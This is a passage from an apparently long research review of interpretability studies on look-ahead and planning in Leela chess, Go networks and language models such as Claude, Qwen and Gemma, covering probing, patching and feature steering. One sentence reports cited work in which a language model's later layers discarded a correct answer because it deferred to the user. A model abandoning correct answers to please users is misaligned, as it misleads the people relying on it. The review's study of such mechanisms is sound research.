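Even where look-ahead works, Leela may not play the move it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* tests what the network would play if it stopped early, by skipping the layers after a chosen one and feeding that layer's activations directly to the part of the network that outputs moves. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer's activations produced the right move but the complete network did not. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, the researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, along with 23,601 that Leela solved.

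Look-ahead appeared to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Probes found that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

With more than a dozen intermediate layers, some could rank the right move first by luck. To address this, the researchers selected forgotten puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still ranked the right move first. In 29.9% of these puzzles, the right move no longer ranked first after they removed the single weight in head L12H12. The solution in those cases depended on information about a future move. The solutions to the rest may depend on other heads or on heuristics.

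The discarded moves were mostly sacrifices, checks and captures, and in 68.3% of cases Leela replaced them with a quiet move. To find out why, the researchers used measures of king safety and threats from an older version of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. For each layer, they calculated the average change in each measure across possible moves, weighted by the probability the layer gave each move. If a layer gave 70% probability to a move that improved king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that reduced it by 20, its king safety score would be 7 − 6 = 1. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the late layers gave increasing weight to safety.

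The researchers then shifted the activations in the second-to-last layer so that Leela would give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 gained and 129 lost. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the shift did more than recover solutions the network had already found. Puzzles often reward aggression, so a more aggressive network would do better on them in any case. The experiment supports the idea that a bias toward safe moves causes the override, but the 71.7% probably overstates how many solutions the shift recovered by removing that override.

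The training target does not explain the failure, because the original search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average when the researchers ran it on the forgotten puzzles. A preference for safe moves presumably helps in ordinary games but hurts in rare positions. The last layer does improve play overall, since play based on the second-to-last layer was about 600 rating points weaker.

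Something similar can happen in language models. The paper cites earlier work in which a language model's intermediate layers contained the correct answer but later layers replaced it, either because the prompt included false examples or because the model deferred to the user. The paper leaves open whether language models also discard solutions reached by a learned algorithm.

### Calculation or memorised patterns

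A critic of the chess findings argued that Leela may have learned multi-move patterns instead of a procedure for looking ahead. Such a pattern might combine a knight that can reach g6, a pawn that has to capture it and a rook with a clear path to h4. A network that had seen enough examples could recognise the combination and play the knight move without looking ahead. The two would generalise differently, because a look-ahead procedure should also work on unusual positions, whereas patterns need many similar examples.

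The critic tested Leela on composed chess problems, which look quite different from positions in real games. Filtering left 1,895 problems with only one winning move, and Leela picked the right first move in slightly more than half of them. The critic reasoned that if Leela had found the checkmate, its estimated chance of winning should have been high. But the estimate was only about 40% on the mates it solved, against about 30% on those it missed. It fell towards zero when White was far behind in material, even though White was winning in every problem. Leela also solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, whereas a player who calculates would find the longer ones harder.

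These results are a good reason to doubt that Leela can calculate in unfamiliar positions. The result on length is the least informative because, as the critic noted, composers of short problems probably choose more surprising first moves. The estimates of winning chances are stronger evidence, but they come from a separate output of the same network, and that output may not use everything the move output does.

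Jenner replied that the problems were probably so hard that Leela often found the first move by luck, because it looked natural for other reasons. To avoid this, his team had removed puzzles that the weak network could solve. The critic thought filtering the composed problems in the same way would invite the opposite complaint, that the test had been rigged against the network. Jenner agreed that look-ahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength, and he expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. But he did not think the test ruled out a substantial role for look-ahead, and the critic had conceded that a mixture would fit the results too.

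The two positions are closer than they seem, because a learned pattern that includes the rook on h4 could count as look-ahead in the sense used here. They still differ on how general the procedure is, which is also what matters most for transfer. A general method for working back from a desired result might be useful outside chess, but a library of chess patterns would not.

Fine-tuning Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate, could help show whether it has learned a general look-ahead procedure or patterns for beating an opponent. A general procedure should adapt quickly to the new goal, while those patterns should be of little use. Jenner expected Leela to learn the task faster than an untrained network would, but mainly because of knowledge closer to pattern recognition, so fast learning alone would not be enough to show general look-ahead.

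Jenner told Filan that concern about models with internal planning had partly motivated the project, but that in hindsight its effect on existential risk was "probably not that amazing". He said the findings were unusually clean because chess is such a simple domain, and suspected that planning inside a language model might look quite different. He also doubts that Leela contains an explicit goal that could be swapped for another. If he is right, Leela is a poor model of the mesa-optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues describe, even if it does compare lines of play.

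### Networks with other training targets

The findings about Leela would carry over more convincingly if look-ahead also appeared in networks that had not learned from a tree search. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on a different target, Stockfish's evaluations of positions. Jenner and colleagues consider that network similar to Leela in architecture and strength, and suggest that it may also have learned look-ahead or search. That is a reasonable guess, but high playing strength cannot confirm it. The network also learned from the results of a search, because Stockfish searches heavily before evaluating a position.

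Karvonen's 2024 work is closer to language modelling because it studied models that learn to predict how the written record of a chess game continues. Karvonen found that these models represent where the pieces are, even though they never receive a picture of the board. Other researchers had found the same for Othello. Next-token prediction can therefore produce a representation of a situation that the text never describes directly.

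However, as with the maps in the maze transformers, a representation of the current board is not evidence of planning. Jenner told Filan that he was less confident that models trained on game records plan, because they have a harder task than Leela and tend to play worse. They would also be harder to test. Researchers know Leela's exact position because it is the input, but they would have to decode these models' own imperfect version of the board before looking for plans based on it.

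The strongest evidence of look-ahead therefore comes from the network with the most search in its training signal. Finding look-ahead in a model trained only on game records would show that it can develop without search in the training signal. Language models trained to play chess by reinforcement learning would be an even closer comparison to frontier language models.

### Reading ladders in Go

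The ladder in Go is a simple test of whether a network can follow a long sequence of moves. Players place stones on a 19×19 grid, and a group of stones is captured when it has no liberties, which are the empty points next to it. In a ladder, the attacker repeatedly reduces a group to one liberty, and the defender extends the group each time to gain another. The stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge and the defender runs out of space. But if one of the defender's stones is already in the path, the group can connect to it and escape.

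Whether to start a ladder can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board. Nearly every move in a ladder is forced, so reading one requires looking ahead along a single line without comparing alternatives. Human beginners learn to do this quickly, but it has been difficult for Go programs.

In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), Haoxing Du studied how the Go program Leela Zero handles ladders. Its 47-million-parameter convolutional network was trained, like the chess network Leela, to predict the outcome of a tree search, and its input contains no information about ladders. On 50 pairs of positions, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% when the path was clear and 3.4% when a stone blocked it. Using patching, Du traced much of this difference to a small part of the network, especially one channel. The signal appeared in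 that channel almost as early as possible, given how far each convolution can carry information across the board.

Leela Zero clearly uses the distant stone, but this doesn't show that it plays out the ladder. A signal that spreads diagonally from one convolution to the next could represent the ladder advancing move by move, or it could equally be a detector for any friendly stone along that diagonal. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing more complicated positions, in which a stone lies on the path but does not help the defender.

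KataGo, a stronger Go program, would be a poor subject for this test because conventional code works out ladders before the network runs and supplies the results as input. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes three input channels that mark the stones a ladder can capture, now and on the two previous turns, and a fourth that marks moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. When Wu removed all such Go-specific features, along with two minor shortcuts for the end of the game, training took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength. KataGo is also trained to predict the opponent's next move as a secondary target, so finding that move in its activations would be weak evidence that networks develop look-ahead without being trained to.

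The architecture may also matter. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared two ten-block Go networks. One used only convolutions, and the other replaced three of its blocks with transformer blocks, in which any point on the board can draw directly on information from any other. Both learned from a million games between strong human players. To test them on ladders, the researchers froze each network and trained a small extra output to predict whether the defender would escape. They used about 1.7 million ladders from real games, and half of those ladders ended in escape.

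| Measure | Convolutions only | With transformer blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |
| Error in judging circular groups | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Games in which an attack on such groups succeeded | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Games won against four KataGo versions | 53.6% | 60.9% |

The first row is not directly comparable with guessing, because the researchers counted every uncertain prediction as wrong, but it still shows a large difference between the two networks. One likely reason is that ten blocks of two convolutions can move information only about twenty points, barely the width of the board, which leaves few layers to use it after it arrives. A convolutional network may therefore fail at ladders because of its limited reach, even if training would otherwise favour reading them. Language models have attention in every layer, so this obstacle would not apply to them.

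### Blind spots and missing evidence

The other rows of the table concern a weakness in KataGo. Ju and colleagues describe an attacking program that lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. The attack succeeds more than 90% of the time, although KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* suggests that the network miscounts the liberties of such groups, and reports that the attack also works to some extent on Leela Zero. KataGo's input marks only stones with one, two or three liberties, so the network has to count larger numbers itself.

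A player who imagined the next few moves correctly would notice that the ring was about to be captured. The failure therefore suggests that KataGo evaluates large groups using learned rules that work in normal games but fail on unusual shapes. The network may still look ahead, because it could represent the right future moves and misjudge the position they lead to, just as Leela can find a winning sacrifice and then reject it. Transformer blocks reduced the problem considerably in Ju and colleagues' tests, so part of it probably comes from the difficulty of combining information across the board.

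The evidence from Go is weaker than the evidence from chess. Neither Du nor Ju and colleagues decoded a particular future move and then changed it to see whether the network would play differently. Ladders and rings are special cases where one correct judgement can replace a long calculation, and neither requires a choice between competing lines. Ju and colleagues also compared only one network of each kind, and these networks were trained to imitate people and were much smaller than the best Go programs. The studies show that Go networks can use distant information and sometimes fail to, but they provide almost no evidence for or against learned search.

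## Planned words inside pretrained language models

In a chess puzzle, researchers know which future moves to look for. Most text could continue in many ways, but a rhyming couplet is more like a puzzle because its last word has to rhyme with the end of the first line. A language model could improvise the second line and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could pick the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it.

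### The rabbit couplet

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To trace where "rabbit" came from, the researchers needed parts of the network they could interpret. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token's activations separately. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a transcoder, with 30 million units, only a few of which are active at a time. These units, called features, often respond to one recognisable concept, such as rabbits. They then calculated how strongly each active feature raised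 or lowered the others and the output. The resulting diagram, a feature circuit, is only a hypothesis about the model, because the transcoder doesn't reproduce the model exactly. The researchers tested it by changing features in the original model.

In the circuit for "rabbit", the sound at the end of "grab it" activates features for words that rhyme with it, including "rabbit" and "habit". These features are active at the line break, before the model starts the second line. The "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which promote the word "like" earlier in the line, and later promote "rabbit" itself. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the wording in the middle of the line to suit "habit". They could also make "green" the likely last word by suppressing the features for both words and adding a "green" feature from another poem. This intervention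 had no effect at any token other than the line break.

Lindsey and colleagues then added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which ends with the planned word instead of a rhyme. The 70% counts every line that ends with the added word, even if nothing earlier in the line prepares for it, as when a bot named Claude "tried to be helpful and green".

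Adding a feature therefore redirected the model's output, which Jenner's team had not managed with Leela. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have missed the plan, or the model may not have planned. They also report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and present the published cases as existence proofs.

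### Forward and backward planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines latent planning as requiring two parts that researchers can test separately. In forward planning, a representation inside the model causes it to produce a particular word or concept after the next token. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that make the planned word or concept fit.

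They require causal evidence because a probe could easily predict later tokens without the model planning them, for example if the model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. They also don't consider forward planning sufficient on its own. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the model can predict "is", the word in between, without that representation.

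Here, a representation that passes the forward test counts as a plan representation, and backward planning is a form of look-ahead. The "rabbit" features pass both tests because they affect both the rhyme and the word "like".

### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In their simplest task, the model has to look only one word ahead. It reads a solved example and then "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate the noun to choose "an" over "a".

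The test set contained 458 such descriptions, of which 105 required "an". All five models chose "a" correctly more than 80% of the time, but only the largest did so for "an". The two smallest always chose "a". A similar task with numbers suggests that the small models can produce the right answer but still choose the wrong word before it. When one dog was left, they could write phrases like "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb.

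In the 14-billion model's circuit, the description activates features for accounting and accountants. These activate features that promote either article before a suitable noun, here "an", and those raise the probability of "an". To test this, the researchers used a transcoder for each layer, which converts the MLP's input *h* into a list of feature activities *z*:

$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$$

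Here *f* is a simple function that leaves most activities at zero, and the weights *W<sub>enc</sub>* and offsets *b<sub>enc</sub>* come from training. A second matrix, *W<sub>dec</sub>*, holds the vector that each feature contributes to the MLP's output. To change the activities from *z* to *z′*, the researchers added the difference to that output:

$$\Delta = W_{dec}(z' - z)$$

The researchers removed planning features where a model had chosen the right article and boosted them to five times their normal level where it had chosen the wrong one. For example, if an "accountant" feature has an activity of 2, removing it subtracts twice its vector, and boosting it adds eight times its vector. When the right article was "an", removal made "an" less likely and boosting made it much more likely. Neither did much when the right article was "a", which makes sense if "a" is the default and needs no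 plan. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

The boost also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often get "an" wrong. When these models failed, they had far fewer planning features active than when they succeeded. Hanna and Ameisen call these models' mechanisms nascent because the link from noun to article exists, but the models often don't represent the noun strongly enough to use it.

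Most of the planning features' influence must pass through intermediate features. When the researchers boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker, and the boost hurt as often as it helped. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the vector for "accountant" happens to resemble the one for "an" and promotes it directly.

The model might instead treat "an accountant" as a single unit and be writing its first part. Hanna and Ameisen respond with the number task, where "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is 1". They think a model is much less likely to store that as a unit. "There is 1" is also a fairly common phrase, so the task doesn't rule out that explanation, but the model still has to do the subtraction before it can choose the verb.

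The results were less consistent in other languages:

| Task | Best result on the rarer form | Effect of changing planning features |
|---|---|---|
| English "a" or "an" | Over 80% correct at 14 billion parameters | Strong for "an" |
| English "is" or "are" | All correct from 8 billion parameters | Strong for "is" |
| Spanish "el" or "la" | No more than 60% correct | Little, because few planning features were active |
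| Chinese measure words, which depend on the noun being counted | Not scored | Switched the word in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models |

The Chinese test used only ten sentences, but it shows that the mechanism is not limited to English articles and verbs.

### Rhymes without much preparation

Ameisen, who had also worked on the Haiku study, was part of a new project that tested whether Qwen-3 models plan couplets as Haiku does. The researchers gave each model 985 first lines, written by a larger Qwen model, to complete. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

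Its circuits mostly showed a different method from Haiku's. After a first line ending in "stayed", the model began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end, features that detect the approaching end of a line made it attend back to "stayed". This brought the "-ayed" sound forward, and the model finished with "laid". Boosting the end-detecting features early in the line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens too soon. When these features were suppressed, those models rhymed fewer than 20% of the couplets they had previously rhymed.

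Hanna and Ameisen also tried to change the rhyme in advance. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme sound and boosted features from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 14-billion-parameter model then ended its line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They compare this with the model's normal rhyming rate of 60%, but that makes the steering look more effective than it was, because they steered only couplets that the model had already rhymed correctly.

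They count the result as forward planning. It is weaker evidence of a plan than the "rabbit" result, because the altered features describe the sound of a word already in the text, whereas "rabbit" appeared nowhere in Haiku's prompt. Changing these features may change the model's record of the first line, which it uses later, just as patching a maze network may change its representation of a wall rather than a route.

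To test for backward planning, the researchers checked whether steering also changes the middle of the line to suit the new rhyme. Suppose the model normally writes "Hope flickers where the shadows laid", but writes a different line ending in "night" when steered. The researchers removed the last word from both lines and had the model complete each one while steering it towards the new sound. If the middle of the steered line had been written to suit the new rhyme, that line should have been easier to complete with it, but the model succeeded about equally often with either line. Steering did change the middle of the line, and in the larger models it did so more than random sampling, but the changes didn't seem to make the new rhyme easier to produce.

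This test could miss some preparation. Many words end in "-ight", so a line may need little adjustment to end in one of them, but a line ending in "rabbit" needs some setup. In a few couplets, the larger models did have features for a specific last word before they reached it. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features in the openings of simple children's stories, the models sometimes produced whole phrases that fit the word, such as "in the night" or "a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the wording before it. These plans covered short phrases rather than whole lines.

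### Planning in some tasks and not in others

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning in these models is piecemeal, with different circuits for different planning tasks. The circuits share only a general pattern, in which features for the planned word activate other features that adjust the words before it. A model learns to plan for common, simple cases, such as choosing "an", before rarer ones, such as writing a couplet, and may never learn the rarer ones if it lacks the capacity for both. Forward planning also improves before backward planning as models grow.

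This agrees with *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, which predicted separate circuits for different tasks. It counts against the stronger hope that understanding one search algorithm in a toy network would explain planning throughout a language model. However, most of these tasks require so little foresight that a general planning procedure would hardly be worth using. Separate circuits for articles and rhymes don't rule out a shared one for harder problems that models of this size cannot solve.

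Next-token training may also give models little reason to plan. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the problem Bachmann and Nagarajan described may apply here, since the training text supplies "an" even when the model would have chosen "a". They add that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own outputs may face more pressure to plan.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found similar unevenness in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They looked for features that promote a token the model will write later, then suppressed those features early. They counted the behavior as planning only if this changed the next token, changed something in between, and removed the later token.

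On the carrot couplet, Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No features passed the test, and the features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last moment. Gemma therefore seems to have improvised the rhyme, so a successful couplet is not evidence of planning.

On short Python programming problems, Gemma sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 problems that the instruction-tuned version had solved. They could label 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. One of the 13 asks for a list of pairs sorted by their second element. Python counts from zero, so the program needs a "1" to refer to that element. When the model was about to write the comma after the list's name, features were already promoting this "1", eight tokens ahead. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the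 comma and never specified how to sort.

Some of these cases may not be plans in any strong sense. The answer to another problem is the *n*-th tetrahedral number, *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. The researchers trace the plan for the "2" in this formula back to a feature in the network's first layer, at the word "find" in the instructions. Gemma reads from left to right, so at that word it had apparently not yet reached the description of what to find. The feature may well help produce the "2", but it can't have encoded a decision to use this formula.

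Gemma without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures were spread at random over the 24 problems, they would all fall in the planned group about once in 80 tries. But the planned problems may be harder. Nainani and colleagues also found plans in the untuned model, and conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but doesn't create it. Hanna and Ameisen's comparison fits this, since untuned Qwen models were slightly better than tuned ones at choosing "an" and much worse at choosing "is".

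### Planned words in a newer Claude model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports a planned rhyme in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a method that does not need a transcoder. The method, called the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations *h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>* at layer *ℓ* and token *t* affects the final layer at the same token or a later one, *t′*. The researchers average this over a thousand texts:

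$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Combining *J<sub>ℓ</sub>* with the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Activations that point in the direction for "fight" tend to make the model output "fight", either as the next token or later.

After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The researchers then swapped only the "fight" and "light" components of the activations. The line now ended in "morning light", so the swap changed both the rhyme and the word before it. This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, but it is a single example, and the researchers give no success rate for couplets.

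The researchers tested the same kind of swap more widely on questions with an unstated intermediate step. When the question was how many legs the animal that spins webs has, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. These results are stronger evidence that the method works than that the model plans words, because an intermediate fact is not a planned word.

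Experiments that swap one concept for another suggest how planning could be piecemeal and still use shared parts. Replacing "France" with "China" in the activations changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, so several circuits can use the same representation. Such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. Hanna and Ameisen likewise observed that their planning features seem to represent the word itself, whether or not the model is planning. A language model may therefore store a planned word in a general format and have separate circuits that use it to complete a rhyme, choose between "a" and "an", or write a line of code. The Sokoban agent's path channels, by contrast, are specific to moves on its board.

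### One target or several

Language models can represent more than one option before they write one. Haiku had at least two candidate words active at the line break, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it used "habit" instead. In the tetrahedral problem, the untuned Gemma model promoted both the "2" of the correct formula and a minus sign from a wrong one, and it used the wrong formula. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula.

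Learned search also requires the model to evaluate its options, and none of these studies shows a model doing that. The circuit for the carrot couplet shows how the rhyme brings up "rabbit" and "habit", but not how the model would judge which of them allows the better line. Learned associations may simply make one word's feature more active, leading the model to choose that word. In the Sokoban agent, by contrast, researchers could see an obstacle weaken one route until another replaced it.

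The Sonnet 4.5 experiments include one explicit choice between two strategies. The model was told about earlier choices of A and that the latest result had made it happy or sad, then asked to consider repeating or switching. The lens strongly showed only the strategy that suited the result, and swapping the strategies reversed the choice. These results show the model's decision but not whether it compared the alternatives. The lens could have missed a comparison, since the directions it reads account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

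If candidates have to be in this format, the model may not have room for many. When Sonnet 4.5 read a long list of unrelated words, the lens found only about six of them at any point, and one or two in any single layer. It found many more when the words shared a category, but nobody has tested whether rhyming words count as a category. The capacity for unrelated words would be enough for "rabbit" and "habit", but probably not for a broad search through unrelated plans.

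The plans are also less complete than those of the Sokoban agent and the tree-climbing transformer, which include the intermediate steps. In the couplets, researchers have found a representation of the last word and its influence on a few words before it, but no representation of the whole line. The evidence therefore supports the claim that pretrained language models represent plans, look a short distance ahead, and choose among candidates. That choice may or may not involve evaluating the candidates.

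Researchers could test whether the model evaluates candidate words by blocking the route to one of them, as a wall blocks a corridor in a maze. For the carrot couplet, they could forbid comparisons in the second line, which would block Haiku's usual route to "rabbit" but leave the rhyme and the carrot unchanged. If the model evaluates how it could reach each word, the "rabbit" features should weaken at the line break, and "habit" should replace "rabbit" as the planned word before the line begins. The instruction might also weaken "rabbit" through a simple association, so researchers would have to trace what weakened it and show that reversing that effect restored the original choice.

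## Probes for future text compared with the Sokoban plan probes

Researchers had to train a transcoder with 30 million features to find the planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Probes take much less compute, so researchers have applied them to many more language models and used them to look for plans covering much longer stretches of text. The Sokoban probes recovered plans that the agent acted on, but a probe on a language model may predict later text well even though the model has not planned it.

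### What the probes predict

Early work looked only a few tokens ahead. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a single activation vector can predict the tokens after the next one. Using vectors from some layers of GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, it matched the model's own later predictions with more than 48% accuracy. Some of this accuracy is unsurprising, because the first words of a common phrase are often enough to predict the rest.

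Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tried to predict properties of a whole response before the model had written any of it. They trained probes, small networks with one hidden layer, on the activations at the prompt in eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes predicted the length of the response, the number of steps in a maths solution, the animal that would appear in a story and the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. They also predicted whether an answer would be correct and whether the model would judge a factual claim correctly. The probes beat random guessing on every classification task and still worked, though less accurately, on a second dataset of the same kind. When asked to estimate the length of their own responses, the models did much worse than the probes.

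Dong and colleagues count any non-trivial prediction by such a probe as evidence of response planning. That definition is too broad for some of these properties. For example, a probe could predict that an answer will be wrong because the model represents the question as difficult, even though the model hasn't planned to answer incorrectly.

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to recover the next paragraph from the activations at the paragraph break before it. They used two methods on the small model Llama-3.2-3B. In the first, they moved the activations into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt and let it write. In the second, they trained a linear map from the activations to a vector summarising the coming paragraph, which a separate decoder turned into text. They then measured how similar the result was to the real paragraph, on a scale where 1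 is the highest similarity:

| Source of the text | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Activations moved into a blank prompt | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map from the activations | 0.55 |
| Full original context | 0.82 |

The activations were therefore about as informative as the paragraph's first five tokens. The linear map usually recovered the general subject but few details. When the researchers tried to recover an outline of the whole document, they got little beyond its subject. In Gemma-2-9B, text generated from the activations had an average similarity to the next topic of 0.48 at the paragraph break, but only 0.12 before it. Pochinkov and colleagues consider this moderate evidence that the model is fairly short-sighted.

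### Why decodable does not mean planned

As Hanna and Ameisen argued with their example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict tokens that the model has not planned. This objection applies especially to Dong and colleagues' experiments, in which the models always picked the most likely next token. The prompt then determines the response, so any activations that record the prompt contain enough information to determine the response too, even if the model hasn't started working it out. A small probe can't reproduce all of the model's computation, but it can learn shortcuts, such as that a story that opens on a farm is likely to introduce a farm animal.

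In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues addressed this problem by training the same kind of probe on the raw board. The equivalent for text would be a probe that receives the prompt but not the answering model's activations. Dong and colleagues compared their classification probes with random guessing, and the weaker baselines in the paragraph study had no access to the original prompt. Neither comparison shows how much a probe could have inferred from the prompt alone.

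Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added a causal test. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. In Llama-3-8B, a probe predicting which of four animals would appear reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer. For the causal test, they replaced the activations at the prompt's last token, in all layers, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The output switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases in every model tested, and usually the original animal stayed the same.

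They also point out that the model has little to prepare in advance. In one story, a "small, curious fox" runs into a garage, but those adjectives would fit many animals.

This is good evidence that the activations at the last token don't determine the choice of animal. It doesn't rule out a plan spread over several tokens, because the model could still read the unaltered activations at the prompt's other tokens. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that they would need to change every relevant feature to get a strong effect. They also found the intervention more effective in Llama-3-8B, the only model they tested that Dong and colleagues had also used. Dong and colleagues had left open whether the information they decoded influences the response.

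### Breadcrumbs and pre-caching

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, give two explanations for why activations contain information about later tokens. The model may compute something for the current prediction that also happens to help later, which they call breadcrumbs. Or it may compute something for a later token even though the result doesn't help with the current prediction, which they call pre-caching.

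Ordinary training can produce both. Let *ℓ<sub>j</sub>* be the prediction error at token *j*, and *θ<sub>i</sub>* the model's weights as used at token *i*. The total gradient is

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with *j* = *i* improve the current prediction, while those with *j* > *i* change the computation at one token to reduce errors at later ones, which encourages pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without the *j* > *i* terms and measured how much worse they performed.

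They first checked the method on a task designed to require pre-caching. The model reads a series of random numbers and sometimes has to add up the sines of multiples of the previous ten numbers. This is easy if it computed each sine as it read the number, but hard if it has to compute all ten at once. When the sum was required 30% of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03. Always answering zero would have given an error of 1.26.

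The difference was much smaller on text. An ordinary model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 3.28, a myopic one 3.40, and a model that could see only the current token 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text. In a second set of models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the difference between ordinary and myopic models grew with size. But those models started from ordinary pretrained weights, so part of the difference may come from the change in training method.

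*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tests the same idea in Gemma 2. Its linear predictors for tokens up to five places further ahead relied more on features that helped directly with the next token than on features associated with pre-caching. It concludes that the information about later tokens comes from breadcrumbs rather than implicit planning.

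That conclusion is too strong for look-ahead as defined here. If a model represents "accountant" and therefore writes "an", the representation counts as a breadcrumb because it helps with the current token, but it is still look-ahead because the model uses a later word to choose the present one. Conversely, a stored sine is pre-caching but doesn't represent a future action. These experiments are evidence against small models doing much computation solely for later tokens, but they can't show how often models look ahead.

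### Reading a rhyme and changing it

Rhymes make it easier to compare the information a probe can decode with the information the model uses. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used both probing and activation patching on couplets in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

Linear probes were trained on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line, then tested on 200 more. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did better than one at the first token of the second line. If the model only gathered information as it wrote, the probe closer to the rhyme should have done better. The line-break probe's advantage was greatest in Gemma-3-27B, at 38 percentage points. In Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters, it was not distinguishable from zero.

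The rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average. In general text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies. Based on the probe results alone, all three of the largest models therefore seem to form a plan at the line break.

For the patching experiment, Ma and Rui used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "doom" and "dread". They replaced activations in a run on one line with those from a run on the other, and counted how often the model's second line rhymed with the other line's last word. In one successful case, the second line ended in "creaking bed" after a patch at the last word. The table gives the success rates for replacing the activations in all layers at one position.

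| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Patching one layer at a time showed that the influence on the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. The effect peaked at layer 33, where 63% of the new lines took the other rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%). The researchers traced the transfer to five attention heads that copy information from the last word to the line break. Patching only what these heads carried from the last word redirected 57% of the rhymes.

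In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the probe could decode the rhyme at the line break, but the models' computation at later tokens drew it from the last word of the first line. Attention may have copied the information to the line break without any later computation using that copy. This result is the most direct evidence that a probe's success does not reliably show where a language model stores a plan, or whether it has one.

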